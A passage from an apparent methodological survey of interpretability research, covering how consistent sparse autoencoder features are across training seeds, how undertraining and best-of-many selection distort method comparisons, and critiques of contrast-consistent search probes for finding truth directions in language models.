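Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, which appears among the TopK rows. But when the variance explained is about equal, the other designs are more stable than TopK, though ReLU uses nearly three times as many active latents.

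The number of latents had no consistent effect on the unstable share. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised it from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2. The decline with size that Paulo and Belrose found therefore does not always hold.

### PW-MCC, a single number for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that papers should routinely report how well separate runs agree. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), the average cosine after Hungarian matching of the decoder directions. For two autoencoders with $m$ latents each,

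$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos\big(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)\big|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. In the three-latent example, PW-MCC is $(0.75 + 0.85 + 0.40)/3 = 0.67$, although only one latent in three is shared. Because PW-MCC has no threshold, a poor match still adds something to the average.

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They present this as a reply to the pessimism that followed Paulo and Belrose's results. The two findings are compatible, because PW-MCC is an average cosine similarity, while Paulo and Belrose reported the share of latents that pass a strict rule, using a different part of the model and twice as many latents. The 0.80 is also somewhat favourable, because it comes from three runs at the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC.

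Here too, averages hide the effect of how often a latent is active. Matched latents that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51, while the most frequent ones had 0.96. An autoencoder can therefore have a high PW-MCC even if many of its rare latents don't reappear in a second run, and a safety researcher may care most about the rare ones.

To check that similar directions have similar meanings, Song and colleagues asked a language model to compare the automatic descriptions of matched latents on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines below 0.11 scored 1.7 on average, and pairs with cosines above 0.58 scored 8.3. But the top group contains 83% of all pairs, so the result does not show whether two latents with a cosine of 0.7 mean the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests testing more directly whether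 a matched latent has the same effect on the model's output. It recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass this test next to how many have a high decoder cosine. Its results are for DINOv2, a vision model, where the share that passes rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

In the ACL version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since an autoencoder whose decoder never moved from a fixed set of directions would have a perfect consistency score (PW-MCC). They accept that exploratory work doesn't need reproducible features, but hold that claims about causes or safety do.

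### Noise or a choice among equivalent descriptions

When a second run does not find a latent from the first, the latent may be an artifact of the first run's starting weights, or it may be one of several equally good ways to represent something real. Suppose a model represents some quantity in a plane, and run A covers the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart. Run B uses the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Either run can reconstruct any point in the plane from two active latents, but the largest cosine between a latent of A and a latent of B is 0.5, so the two runs share no latents.

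Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The decoder directions of unstable latents filled fewer dimensions than those of stable ones (an effective rank of about 65% of the space, compared with 81%), and the subspace from one run captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own subspaces did. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because a subspace with 65% of the dimensions would capture about 65% of the squared length of random directions. Better evidence comes from a classifier they trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked nearly as well on another run, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of around 0.7. Calling every latent unstable would score about 0.2.

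Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with known features. Eighty features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and another twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty in nearly every run. A latent for one of the twenty recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself did recur. This shows that latents can be unstable when different sets of them describe the same features equally well, but they acknowledge that it does not prove all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

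A theorem by Song and colleagues states that two TopK autoencoders that perfectly reconstruct suitable data must learn the same directions, up to order and scale. The theorem assumes the spark condition, under which no activation can be built from at most $k$ latents in two different ways. The case that Gerasimov and colleagues constructed, with twenty directions in one plane, violates this condition whenever $k$ is at least 2, because many different pairs of directions produce the same point. The theorem therefore does not apply to their case, and the two results do not conflict.

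Its other assumptions are also far from practice. Real autoencoders do not reconstruct perfectly, and the proof relies on $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ specially chosen activations, a number with more than 360 digits for $m = 16{,}384$ latents and $k = 64$. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle but gives no reason to expect it from a particular autoencoder.

Two runs can agree poorly even when both recover the true features well. In an experiment from the same paper, Song and colleagues gave autoencoders 160 latents for 80 true features. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with only 0.77, because each used its spare latents differently.

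Another possibility is that the model has more real features than the autoencoder can hold, and each run learns a different selection. If the roughly 1,600 unstable latents in each run were random draws from a fixed pool of features, the pool would need at least 32,000 features for a given one to have at most a 5% chance of reappearing in another run. That is twice the size of the autoencoder, but the data don't rule it out.

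Pure noise explains the evidence least well, because it would not account for why unstable latents occupy a recognisable region in every run, or why some remain even after very long training. Whichever explanation is right, the individual direction of an unstable latent has not been shown to be a unit of the model. A researcher who finds an interesting unstable latent can claim that the subspace around it recurs, if it does, but not that the latent itself is a feature.

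### Making features more stable

To get more stable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Its autointerpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, more than the evaluation noise Chanin measured on a GPT-2 autoencoder. Its sparse probing score rose from 0.656 to 0.673, which was within that noise. Some of the selected latents became less stable during the extra training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

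Another approach is to add a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss, as Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. With the penalty, the share of latents that pass Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from under 2% to about 35% in TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. They used only three seeds, which form three pairs of runs, but the gain appeared at all four sparsity levels, and an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

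The cause of the increase is harder to establish. The 35% is a share of the latents that survived training, and at $k = 40$ the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a smaller relative increase than the rise in the percentage. The baseline was also unusually weak. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7, compared with about 75% in the main experiment on GPT-2.

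A fair comparison would require training an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,700 latents from the start. Jedryszek and Crook did not do this, though they suspect such an autoencoder would learn largely similar features. Without that comparison, the possibility that the result is mainly an effect of size can't be ruled out.

They also report that the penalty raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0% (p < 0.0001). Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to change the text it writes. But the p-value was calculated as if the three prompts per latent were independent, and the comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised autoencoder because they had no valid description. If those latents counted as failures, the rate would be 8.0%, which is not significantly different from 6.3% (p ≈ 0.17). The test also used only one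 trained autoencoder of each kind, so it can't show how either rate varies between training seeds.

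## How long to train before comparing

A comparison with many training seeds can still favour the wrong method if every run stops too early. A run is undertrained if it stops while the compared scores or features are still changing. Undertrained runs can make a method look better than it is because methods learn at different speeds, the training schedule may not have finished, and some scores are better early in training than late.

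### When learning curves cross

Suppose the reconstruction losses of two methods follow these curves, with $t$ in units of 10 million tokens:

$$L_A(t) = 0.20 + \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{t}}, \qquad L_B(t) = 0.18 + \frac{0.40}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

The constants 0.20 and 0.18 are the losses after unlimited training, so method B is better in the long run. But B learns more slowly, and A leads for the first 250 million tokens:

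| Tokens | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.390 | 0.433 | A by 0.043 |
| 50 million | 0.334 | 0.359 | A by 0.025 |
| 100 million | 0.295 | 0.306 | A by 0.012 |
| 250 million | 0.260 | 0.260 | equal |
| 500 million | 0.242 | 0.237 | B by 0.006 |

For curves of the form $a + b/\sqrt{t}$, the crossing point is

$$t^* = \left(\frac{b_B - b_A}{a_A - a_B}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.10}{0.02}\right)^2 = 25,$$

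or 250 million tokens. If B's long-run advantage were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the curves would not cross until a billion tokens. Small gains, which are the usual kind, can therefore take the longest to appear.

More training seeds do not help here. If the standard deviation between runs of one method is 0.010, five runs per method at 50 million tokens would typically put A ahead with a p-value below 0.005. That result is correct for autoencoders trained to that length, but it would mislead anyone who plans to train on 500 million tokens.

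### Schedules that have not finished

Training code usually changes some settings during a run. In a sparsity warm-up, the penalty $\lambda$ starts near zero and rises to its final value. A run that stops during the warm-up has trained with a weaker penalty than the reported one, so it keeps more latents active and reconstructs better.

Stopping a method halfway through its penalty warm-up could produce a false gain in reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ReLU autoencoders at several penalty strengths, and their results show how large that gain could be. On Gemma-2-2B, halving the penalty from 0.060 to 0.030 raised loss recovered from 0.964 to 0.984 and the number of active latents from 84 to 271. Readers could detect the problem from the measured $L_0$ but not from the penalty printed in the paper.

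Towards the end of a run, most training code lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep jumping around a good solution, and lowering it lets them settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore not equivalent to the final checkpoint of a shorter run on the same number of tokens.

In the experiment with twelve Matryoshka runs, Chanin lowered the learning rate over the last 60 million of 300 million training tokens. Of the nine checkpoints per run that entered the analysis, seven came from before the decay and one from its end. A variant that benefits more than the others from the decay would therefore compare less favorably in the averages over these checkpoints than at the end of training.

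### From 5 million to 500 million tokens

Ghosh and colleagues trained four designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on three language models: Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. For each configuration they trained separate autoencoders on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. To obtain the smaller budgets, they kept a random 1, 5 or 10% of each fresh batch of activations. The scores below belong to BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents and $k = 80$:

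| Tokens | Loss recovered | Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | Autointerpretability | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 0.815 | 0.555 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.833 | 0.540 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 0.835 | 0.578 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.573 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that reconstruction settles early, often well before 500 million tokens. That is true for training a usable autoencoder, but less true for ranking designs. At 500 million tokens, the Matryoshka autoencoder has a loss recovered of 0.985, which is 0.002 below that of the BatchTopK autoencoder of the same size and $k$. Cutting BatchTopK's training to 5 million tokens lowers its loss recovered by 0.008, four times the difference between the designs.

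The other scores rise and fall across training budgets. Each configuration was run only once per budget, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of this. The score for sparse probing with one latent varied greatly between seeds in Chanin's experiment, and here it moves up by 0.055 and down by 0.058 with no visible trend.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared training budgets with paired t-tests, using one pair of autoencoders per configuration, and they treat several non-significant results as signs of parity. The tests for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B have little power because they cover only four configurations. For SCR, the 5-million-token autoencoders scored 0.055 higher on average than the 500-million-token ones, but the p-value was 0.17.

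Some published rankings change with training length. At $k = 80$ and about 65,000 latents, BatchTopK beat Matryoshka on sparse probing by 0.793 to 0.756 after 5 million tokens but lost by 0.731 to 0.782 after 500 million. This is only weak evidence that longer training changes which method scores higher, because Matryoshka led at both training lengths in the other three configurations on Gemma-2-2B, and seed noise could produce one reversal in four.

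BatchTopK and JumpReLU provide a more convincing case on the autointerpretability score. The table gives BatchTopK's average lead over four configurations (two sizes and two sparsity levels):

| Tokens | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −0.013 | +0.002 |
| 50 million | +0.014 | +0.029 |
| 500 million | +0.020 | +0.037 |

On Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU led in all four configurations at 5 million tokens. At 500 million, BatchTopK led in three and trailed by 0.001 in the fourth. A team comparing the two designs at 5 million tokens would have chosen JumpReLU for Gemma-2-2B and found no difference on Pythia-160M. With so many scores and pairs of designs, some reversals will occur by chance, but a steady change in the same direction on two models is harder to attribute to chance. On Qwen3-8B, where only two configurations are available, the lead barely changed.

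### How many features match the fully trained autoencoder

Ghosh and colleagues also matched each smaller run's latents to those of the 500-million-token run, using Paulo and Belrose's rule with the 0.7 threshold. The share of latents that passed grew with every increase in tokens:

| Model and design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
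| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

An autoencoder can come close to its final reconstruction score while most of its latents still differ from their fully trained versions. Researchers therefore need to train it longer to make claims about single latents than to get good reconstruction.

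How much more is unclear, because the study has no second 500-million-token run with different starting weights. If two such runs shared only 35% of their latents, the BatchTopK figure of 28.9% on Gemma-2-2B would be close to the highest overlap one could expect. If they shared 80%, it would be far below that.

The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latents have the same position in both autoencoders (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent.

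The pair at position 2782 shows how a shared starting direction can match latents that respond to different things. One latent responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code, and their average cosine is below 0.2. Among 65,000 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest to a given latent has a cosine of only about 0.09. A slight similarity left over from a shared starting direction can exceed that and determine the match.

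This matters most for what Ghosh and colleagues call counterpart agreement, the share of latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner, even if the cosine similarity is low. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, agreement was already 67% at 5 million tokens. They take this as evidence that the short run had found recognisable versions of the final features, but some of the matched latents may have only their initialisation in common.

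The 0.7 threshold removes most such pairs but not latents that never became active. This may be one reason ReLU has so many matches at 5 million tokens. Excluding inactive latents would test this.

The growth in matches with longer training is probably real. Similarity left over from the shared starting point should add the most matches to the 5-million-token run, which had the least training to move it away from that point.

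Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow without limit, a run on a random fraction of the data will find the same latents as a run on all of it. The losses on both samples approach the same limiting loss, and both runs approach a minimum of that loss. The proof assumes that every minimum contains the same latents, though possibly in a different order. The unstable latents in GPT-2 are evidence against that assumption. The theorem also doesn't give the number of tokens needed.

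### Tokens, steps and repeated data

Ghosh and colleagues describe their shortest runs inconsistently. They write that they held the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, but also that they used each selected activation only once, in batches of 2,048. Using 5 million activations once takes about 2,440 steps, whereas using 500 million takes about 244,000, so the two statements cannot both be true if the batch size was the same for every budget.

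The measured sparsity suggests that runs of 2,440 steps ended at or near the full sparsity penalty, although the stated warm-up lasts 5,000 steps. At the strongest penalty, 0.060, the ReLU autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens (2,440 steps) had 83.4 active latents, almost the same as the 84.0 after 500 million tokens. If the penalty had risen evenly over 5,000 steps, it would have reached only about 0.029, and the autoencoder should have had about 270 active latents, like those trained at 0.030.

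The warm-up therefore probably finished, which leaves two main explanations. The researchers may have shortened the schedule for the smaller budgets, in which case the runs differed in both data and steps. Or they may have kept the full number of steps by reusing activations, about 100 times each at 5 million tokens. Determining which happened would require checking the training code, because the paper's text is not enough to tell.

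The two explanations have different practical consequences. If the activations were reused, the results show that 5 million distinct activations nearly suffice for reconstruction after 244,000 steps, but they don't support stopping after 2,440 steps to save compute.

Other evidence suggests that reusing stored activations works. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that quality depends mainly on the number of distinct activations. Beyond a fairly small number, fresh activations helped little, and repeating the stored ones preserved both reconstruction and interpretability scores. They tested this on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. These scores don't show whether the latents would match those of an autoencoder trained on fresh data.

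A paper should give the number of distinct activations, the number of steps and the batch size, because two runs reported as "50 million tokens" can differ tenfold in steps. A comparison is fair only if both methods have the same values or the paper explains why they differ.

### Scores that get worse with more training

Some scores fall as training continues, so an undertrained autoencoder looks better than a finished one. Chanin scored 27 checkpoints from each of his four runs on 1.5 billion tokens and fitted a straight line to each score after the first 100 million. The table lists the slopes for the two BatchTopK autoencoders, in score units per billion tokens, for different numbers $N$ of zeroed latents:

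| $N$ | TPP, $k = 50$ | TPP, $k = 100$ | SCR, $k = 50$ | SCR, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.039 | +0.016 | −0.040 | −0.019 |
| 10 | +0.010 | +0.028 | −0.065 | −0.033 |
| 20 | −0.017 | +0.014 | −0.065 | −0.070 |
| 50 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.077 | −0.066 |
| 100 | −0.046 | −0.056 | −0.083 | −0.103 |
| 500 | −0.030 | −0.062 | −0.038 | −0.060 |

At a slope of −0.065 per billion tokens, the SCR score at $N = 10$ of the BatchTopK autoencoder with $k = 50$ falls by about 0.09 over 1.4 billion tokens. The autoencoder would therefore have scored that much higher if training had stopped at 100 million tokens. This difference is about three times 0.031, the smallest reliable difference for a Gemma autoencoder given evaluation noise.

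TPP and SCR scores also fell during training for the Matryoshka autoencoders at $N = 50$ and above. Each design had only one run, but the same declines at high $N$ appeared in the twelve shorter Matryoshka runs. Reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, autointerpretability and RAVEL disentanglement all improved over the 1.5 billion tokens.

At $N = 10$, the setting Chanin treats as standard, TPP improved with training for all four autoencoders. It got worse only at high $N$, so his statement that TPP gets worse the more an autoencoder trains is too broad. The slopes start at 100 million tokens, so they support only the claim that a partly trained autoencoder can look better than a fully trained one, not his claim that an untrained autoencoder looks better than a trained one.

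Ghosh and colleagues' scores on Qwen3-8B show a similar pattern for SCR with $N = 20$:

| Design | 5 million tokens | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, $k = 80$ | 0.282 | 0.258 | 0.180 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 160$ | 0.273 | 0.212 | −0.012 |
| JumpReLU, target $L_0 = 80$ | 0.336 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| JumpReLU, target $L_0 = 160$ | 0.301 | 0.231 | 0.158 |
| Matryoshka, $k = 80$ | 0.290 | 0.365 | 0.372 |
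| Matryoshka, $k = 160$ | 0.334 | 0.345 | 0.323 |

At $k = 80$, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK grew from 0.008 to 0.192, and more than half of that growth came from BatchTopK's score falling. Matryoshka's lead of 30 to 40% on SCR in SAEBench may therefore also depend on how long the autoencoders were trained. The pattern did not hold on Pythia-160M, where the Matryoshka scores fell as well.

Absorption, the fault in which a concept's main latents fail to activate and others activate instead, also tends to get worse with training in ReLU autoencoders. It was higher after 500 million tokens than after 5 million in all twelve ReLU configurations on each of two models, by an average of 0.10 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.18 on Pythia-160M. A new method trained briefly could therefore show less absorption than a fully trained ReLU baseline even if its design is no better.

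Short training can hide much of an architecture's advantage. On Gemma-2-2B, increasing training from 5 to 500 million tokens reduced absorption in Matryoshka autoencoders from 0.054 to 0.016 but raised it in BatchTopK autoencoders from 0.080 to 0.111, averaged over four configurations. Matryoshka's advantage therefore grew from 0.026 to 0.095.

A score that declines throughout training may still measure quality, because an autoencoder can get worse as it trains. For example, the sparsity penalty can encourage absorption, in which a specific latent stands in for a general one and so reduces the number of active latents. Chanin argues that a score which declines throughout training must respond to something other than quality, but the decline of SCR and TPP alone does not prove that they are faulty. Chanin also has separate evidence against them from artificial data with known features. When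 a score declines with training, one method's lead over another is hard to interpret unless both have trained for equally long.

### Showing that a ranking has settled

The most direct check is to plot each method's score against the number of training tokens, with one line per training run. If two lines are still approaching each other at the end of the plot, they may cross with more training, which a table of final scores would not show.

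Every point on the plot should come from an autoencoder whose learning rate has fully decayed. The points can share one main run. For example, a run on 500 million tokens might keep its learning rate constant for the first 400 million and lower it over the last 100 million. Researchers can save checkpoints at 100 and 200 million tokens, then train copies of them for another 25 and 50 million tokens, respectively, while decaying the learning rate. This gives finished autoencoders at 125, 250 and 500 million tokens for 15% more training compute than the main run alone. The warm-ups must end before the first checkpoint is copied.

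In the invented example, the three points would show A ahead by 0.008, then no difference, then B ahead by 0.006. The ranking at 500 million tokens is right, but the gap is still growing towards 0.02, so the plot supports the claim that B is better but does not yet show by how much.

Researchers can also estimate how much the gap has left to change. If both losses follow curves with $1/\sqrt{t}$, the gap's remaining change is

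$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2} - 1} \approx 2.4$$

times its change over the last doubling of tokens. Between 25 and 50 million tokens, A's lead fell from 0.043 to 0.025, a change of −0.0185. The remaining change should then be about −0.045, which would turn the lead of 0.025 into a deficit of 0.020. That matches the true long-run difference, and a team with only 50 million tokens could have calculated it.

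This calculation can serve as a warning but cannot establish a gain. The factor depends on the shape of the curve. It is 1 for losses that fall as $1/t$ and 5.3 for losses that fall as $1/t^{1/4}$. The extrapolation also magnifies noise. If the gap at each budget has an independent standard error of 0.005, the estimated long-run gap has a standard error of about 0.021.

For scores such as autointerpretability, which need not follow a smooth curve, researchers can test directly whether the gap between two methods changes from one training budget to another. If both points for each method come from the same training run, subtracting one from the other cancels any lasting advantage of that run. The change in the gap still includes evaluation noise from four scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.004, the change has a standard deviation of 0.008 and must exceed about 0.022 to be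 distinguishable from noise. Evaluating each autoencoder five times lowers this threshold to about 0.010. Researchers still need several seeds per method to show that the change is typical of the methods.

Researchers should also compare methods at the same number of active latents, which equal token budgets do not guarantee. Ghosh and colleagues also tried farthest-point sampling, which chooses activations that are far apart from one another. It gave higher autointerpretability scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons. But on Gemma-2-2B, it also left BatchTopK autoencoders with about 30% fewer active latents than their nominal $k$, and sparser autoencoders tend to score higher on that model.

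A BatchTopK autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on 50 million tokens with farthest-point sampling, scored 0.811 with 116 active latents. Random sampling gave 0.835 with 80 active latents and 0.778 with 160, and linear interpolation between these two points gives 0.809 at 116. At equal sparsity, the advantage of farthest-point sampling almost disappears in this case.

If two methods need different amounts of compute per token, a report should plot results against total compute as well as tokens. Chanin's Matryoshka variants differ in this way because drawing more nested sizes at each step slows training. A slower variant that wins at equal tokens could lose if the faster one trained on more tokens in the time saved.

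A team that cannot do long training runs can report which method is better at the training length it used and state that length in the claim. Users who will train for about that long need this comparison.

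## Reporting the best of many runs, layers or features

A team that publishes only its best result can report a false gain, even if it trains for long enough and uses plenty of seeds. The best of several equally good runs scores above their average, and the gap grows with the number of runs. The same happens when researchers pick the best layer, prompt or latent.

### How much the best run gains by luck

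Suppose the scores of a method's runs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ independent runs then scores $\mu + e_n\sigma$ on average, where

$$e_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table applies this to the earlier invented comparison of training runs, where $\sigma = 0.0108$. The last column gives the chance that the best run beats a single run of an equally good rival. This is $n/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to come first.

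| Runs to choose from | $e_n$ | Excess in the example | Chance of beating one rival run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.009 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.013 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.017 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.020 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.027 | 99% |

Method B's lead in that example was 0.012, so picking the best of five runs is enough to produce it. Giving both methods the same number of runs removes the bias only if they are equally noisy. If two equally good methods get ten runs each and have standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.010, the noisier method's best run leads by 0.015 on average.

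Rescoring the winning run with a new evaluation seed corrects only for evaluation noise. In the example, the noise between training runs is much larger, so about 0.011 of the 0.013 excess for five runs would remain. Removing that part would require training the method again.

Layers of one model tend to give similar scores, which reduces the inflation from reporting the best layer. If the scores of every pair of layers have correlation $\rho$, the inflation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be for independent layers. With $\rho = 0.8$, the best of twenty layers gains 0.84 standard deviations instead of 1.87.

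How researchers choose the run matters as much as how many they have. Suppose they keep the run with the lowest training loss, which requires no labels, and then measure its accuracy on labelled test data. If low loss and high accuracy have correlation $c$ across runs, the chosen run's expected accuracy is $\mu + c\,e_n\sigma$. The increase over $\mu$ is real because anyone who repeats the whole procedure can expect the same accuracy. Since that procedure includes training $n$ runs and keeping one, a fair comparison requires $n$ runs of the rival method too.

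Choosing by test accuracy gives the full excess of $e_n\sigma$, but users of an unsupervised method usually have no labels, so they can't repeat that choice.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) chooses among its runs by a loss that needs no labels, but it also uses the test labels in one small step. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones. CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It then subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the answer word alone no longer separates the two groups.

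A linear probe assigns each statement a probability $p$ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p(x_i^+) - \big(1 - p(x_i^-)\big)\Big]^2 + \min\big\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\big\}^2,$$

where $n$ is now the number of questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

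Burns and colleagues trained the probe from ten random starting directions and kept the one with the lowest loss. They tested it on ten datasets with six language models, but left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training data included most of the datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent. Zero-shot means asking the model directly, with its answers balanced between the two options. The principal-component method splits the questions along the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most.

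| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Principal component | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

Burns and colleagues report that their method's 4-point lead over zero-shot is significant at the 0.00001 level. Their test treats 3,800 test questions as independent samples, so the result applies only to these models, datasets and chosen probes. A paired t-test across the five language models, whose gains range from −2.2 to +12.7 points, gives a p-value of 0.18. Neither test accounts for variation between restarts, because the paper reports only the selected run's accuracy. The principal-component method needs no restarts and comes within 1.1 points of their method.

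One prominent result, that CCS resists misleading prompts, depends on a single model. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of each question to mislead the models. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The zero-shot accuracy of the other five models changed by between −2.8 and +3.2 points. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, objected that the misleading text had no significant effect on those five models, so they could not show whether CCS resists it. Burns and colleagues report all of these figures and acknowledge that most of the models were robust. UnifiedQA's drop of 9.5 points is too far outside the range of the other models to be just the largest of six chance fluctuations.

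### High scores from untrained probes

The CCS loss does not indicate which side of the direction means "yes". Burns and colleagues try both labellings on the test set and keep the more accurate one. For a useless probe that guesses independently on each of 400 questions, this raises expected accuracy only from 50% to 52%.

The answers of real probes aren't independent, as Roger (2023) showed in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J with ten seeds on the datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Untrained probes with random directions averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Reversing a direction reverses all its answers, so random probes would average exactly 50% if the test labels weren't used to choose which side of each direction counts as true. Many random directions evidently separate true from false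 answers quite well. Roger therefore recommends comparing CCS with random probes rather than with 50%.

In a reply under the post, Burns pointed out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes do this well for most models and datasets. Roger left out the difficult datasets, which gives some support to that doubt.

Roger also looked for other directions that work by training a probe, requiring the next one to be at right angles to it, and repeating this until he had twenty. Their average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all datasets, it went from 92% for the first direction to 91% for the second. Removing a single direction, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, brought accuracy down to about 50%, so the twenty directions don't reflect twenty separate pieces of information.

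For each dataset with high accuracy, ten seeds found roughly the same direction, so the choice of restart hardly mattered there. But a low training loss did not guarantee a good probe. On unseen questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, the value for a probe that outputs 0.4 for every statement. Overfitting is easy because 600 training questions with one prompt give 1,200 statements, while GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe can then fit almost any even split of the training questions, including a meaningless one.

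### A loss that cannot identify knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss has the same weakness even with unlimited data. Let $h$ be any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether the text mentions a banana. Take a probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$, where $q_i$ is question $i$. The loss for that question is

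$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0,$$

because $h$ is either 0 or 1. A probe for bananas therefore reaches the same perfect loss as a probe for truth. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

They used 50 seeds per method and reported all of them, because they wanted to know how robust the methods were. The main experiments used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters:

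- They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews' sentiment fell to about 50%, and a substantial number of seeds identified the added word with 100% accuracy.
- They inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, again at random. CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment, this time without splitting into two groups of seeds.
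- They described Alice as an anti-capitalist who never gives "company" as the topic of a text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave her answer, and the rest gave the correct topic.

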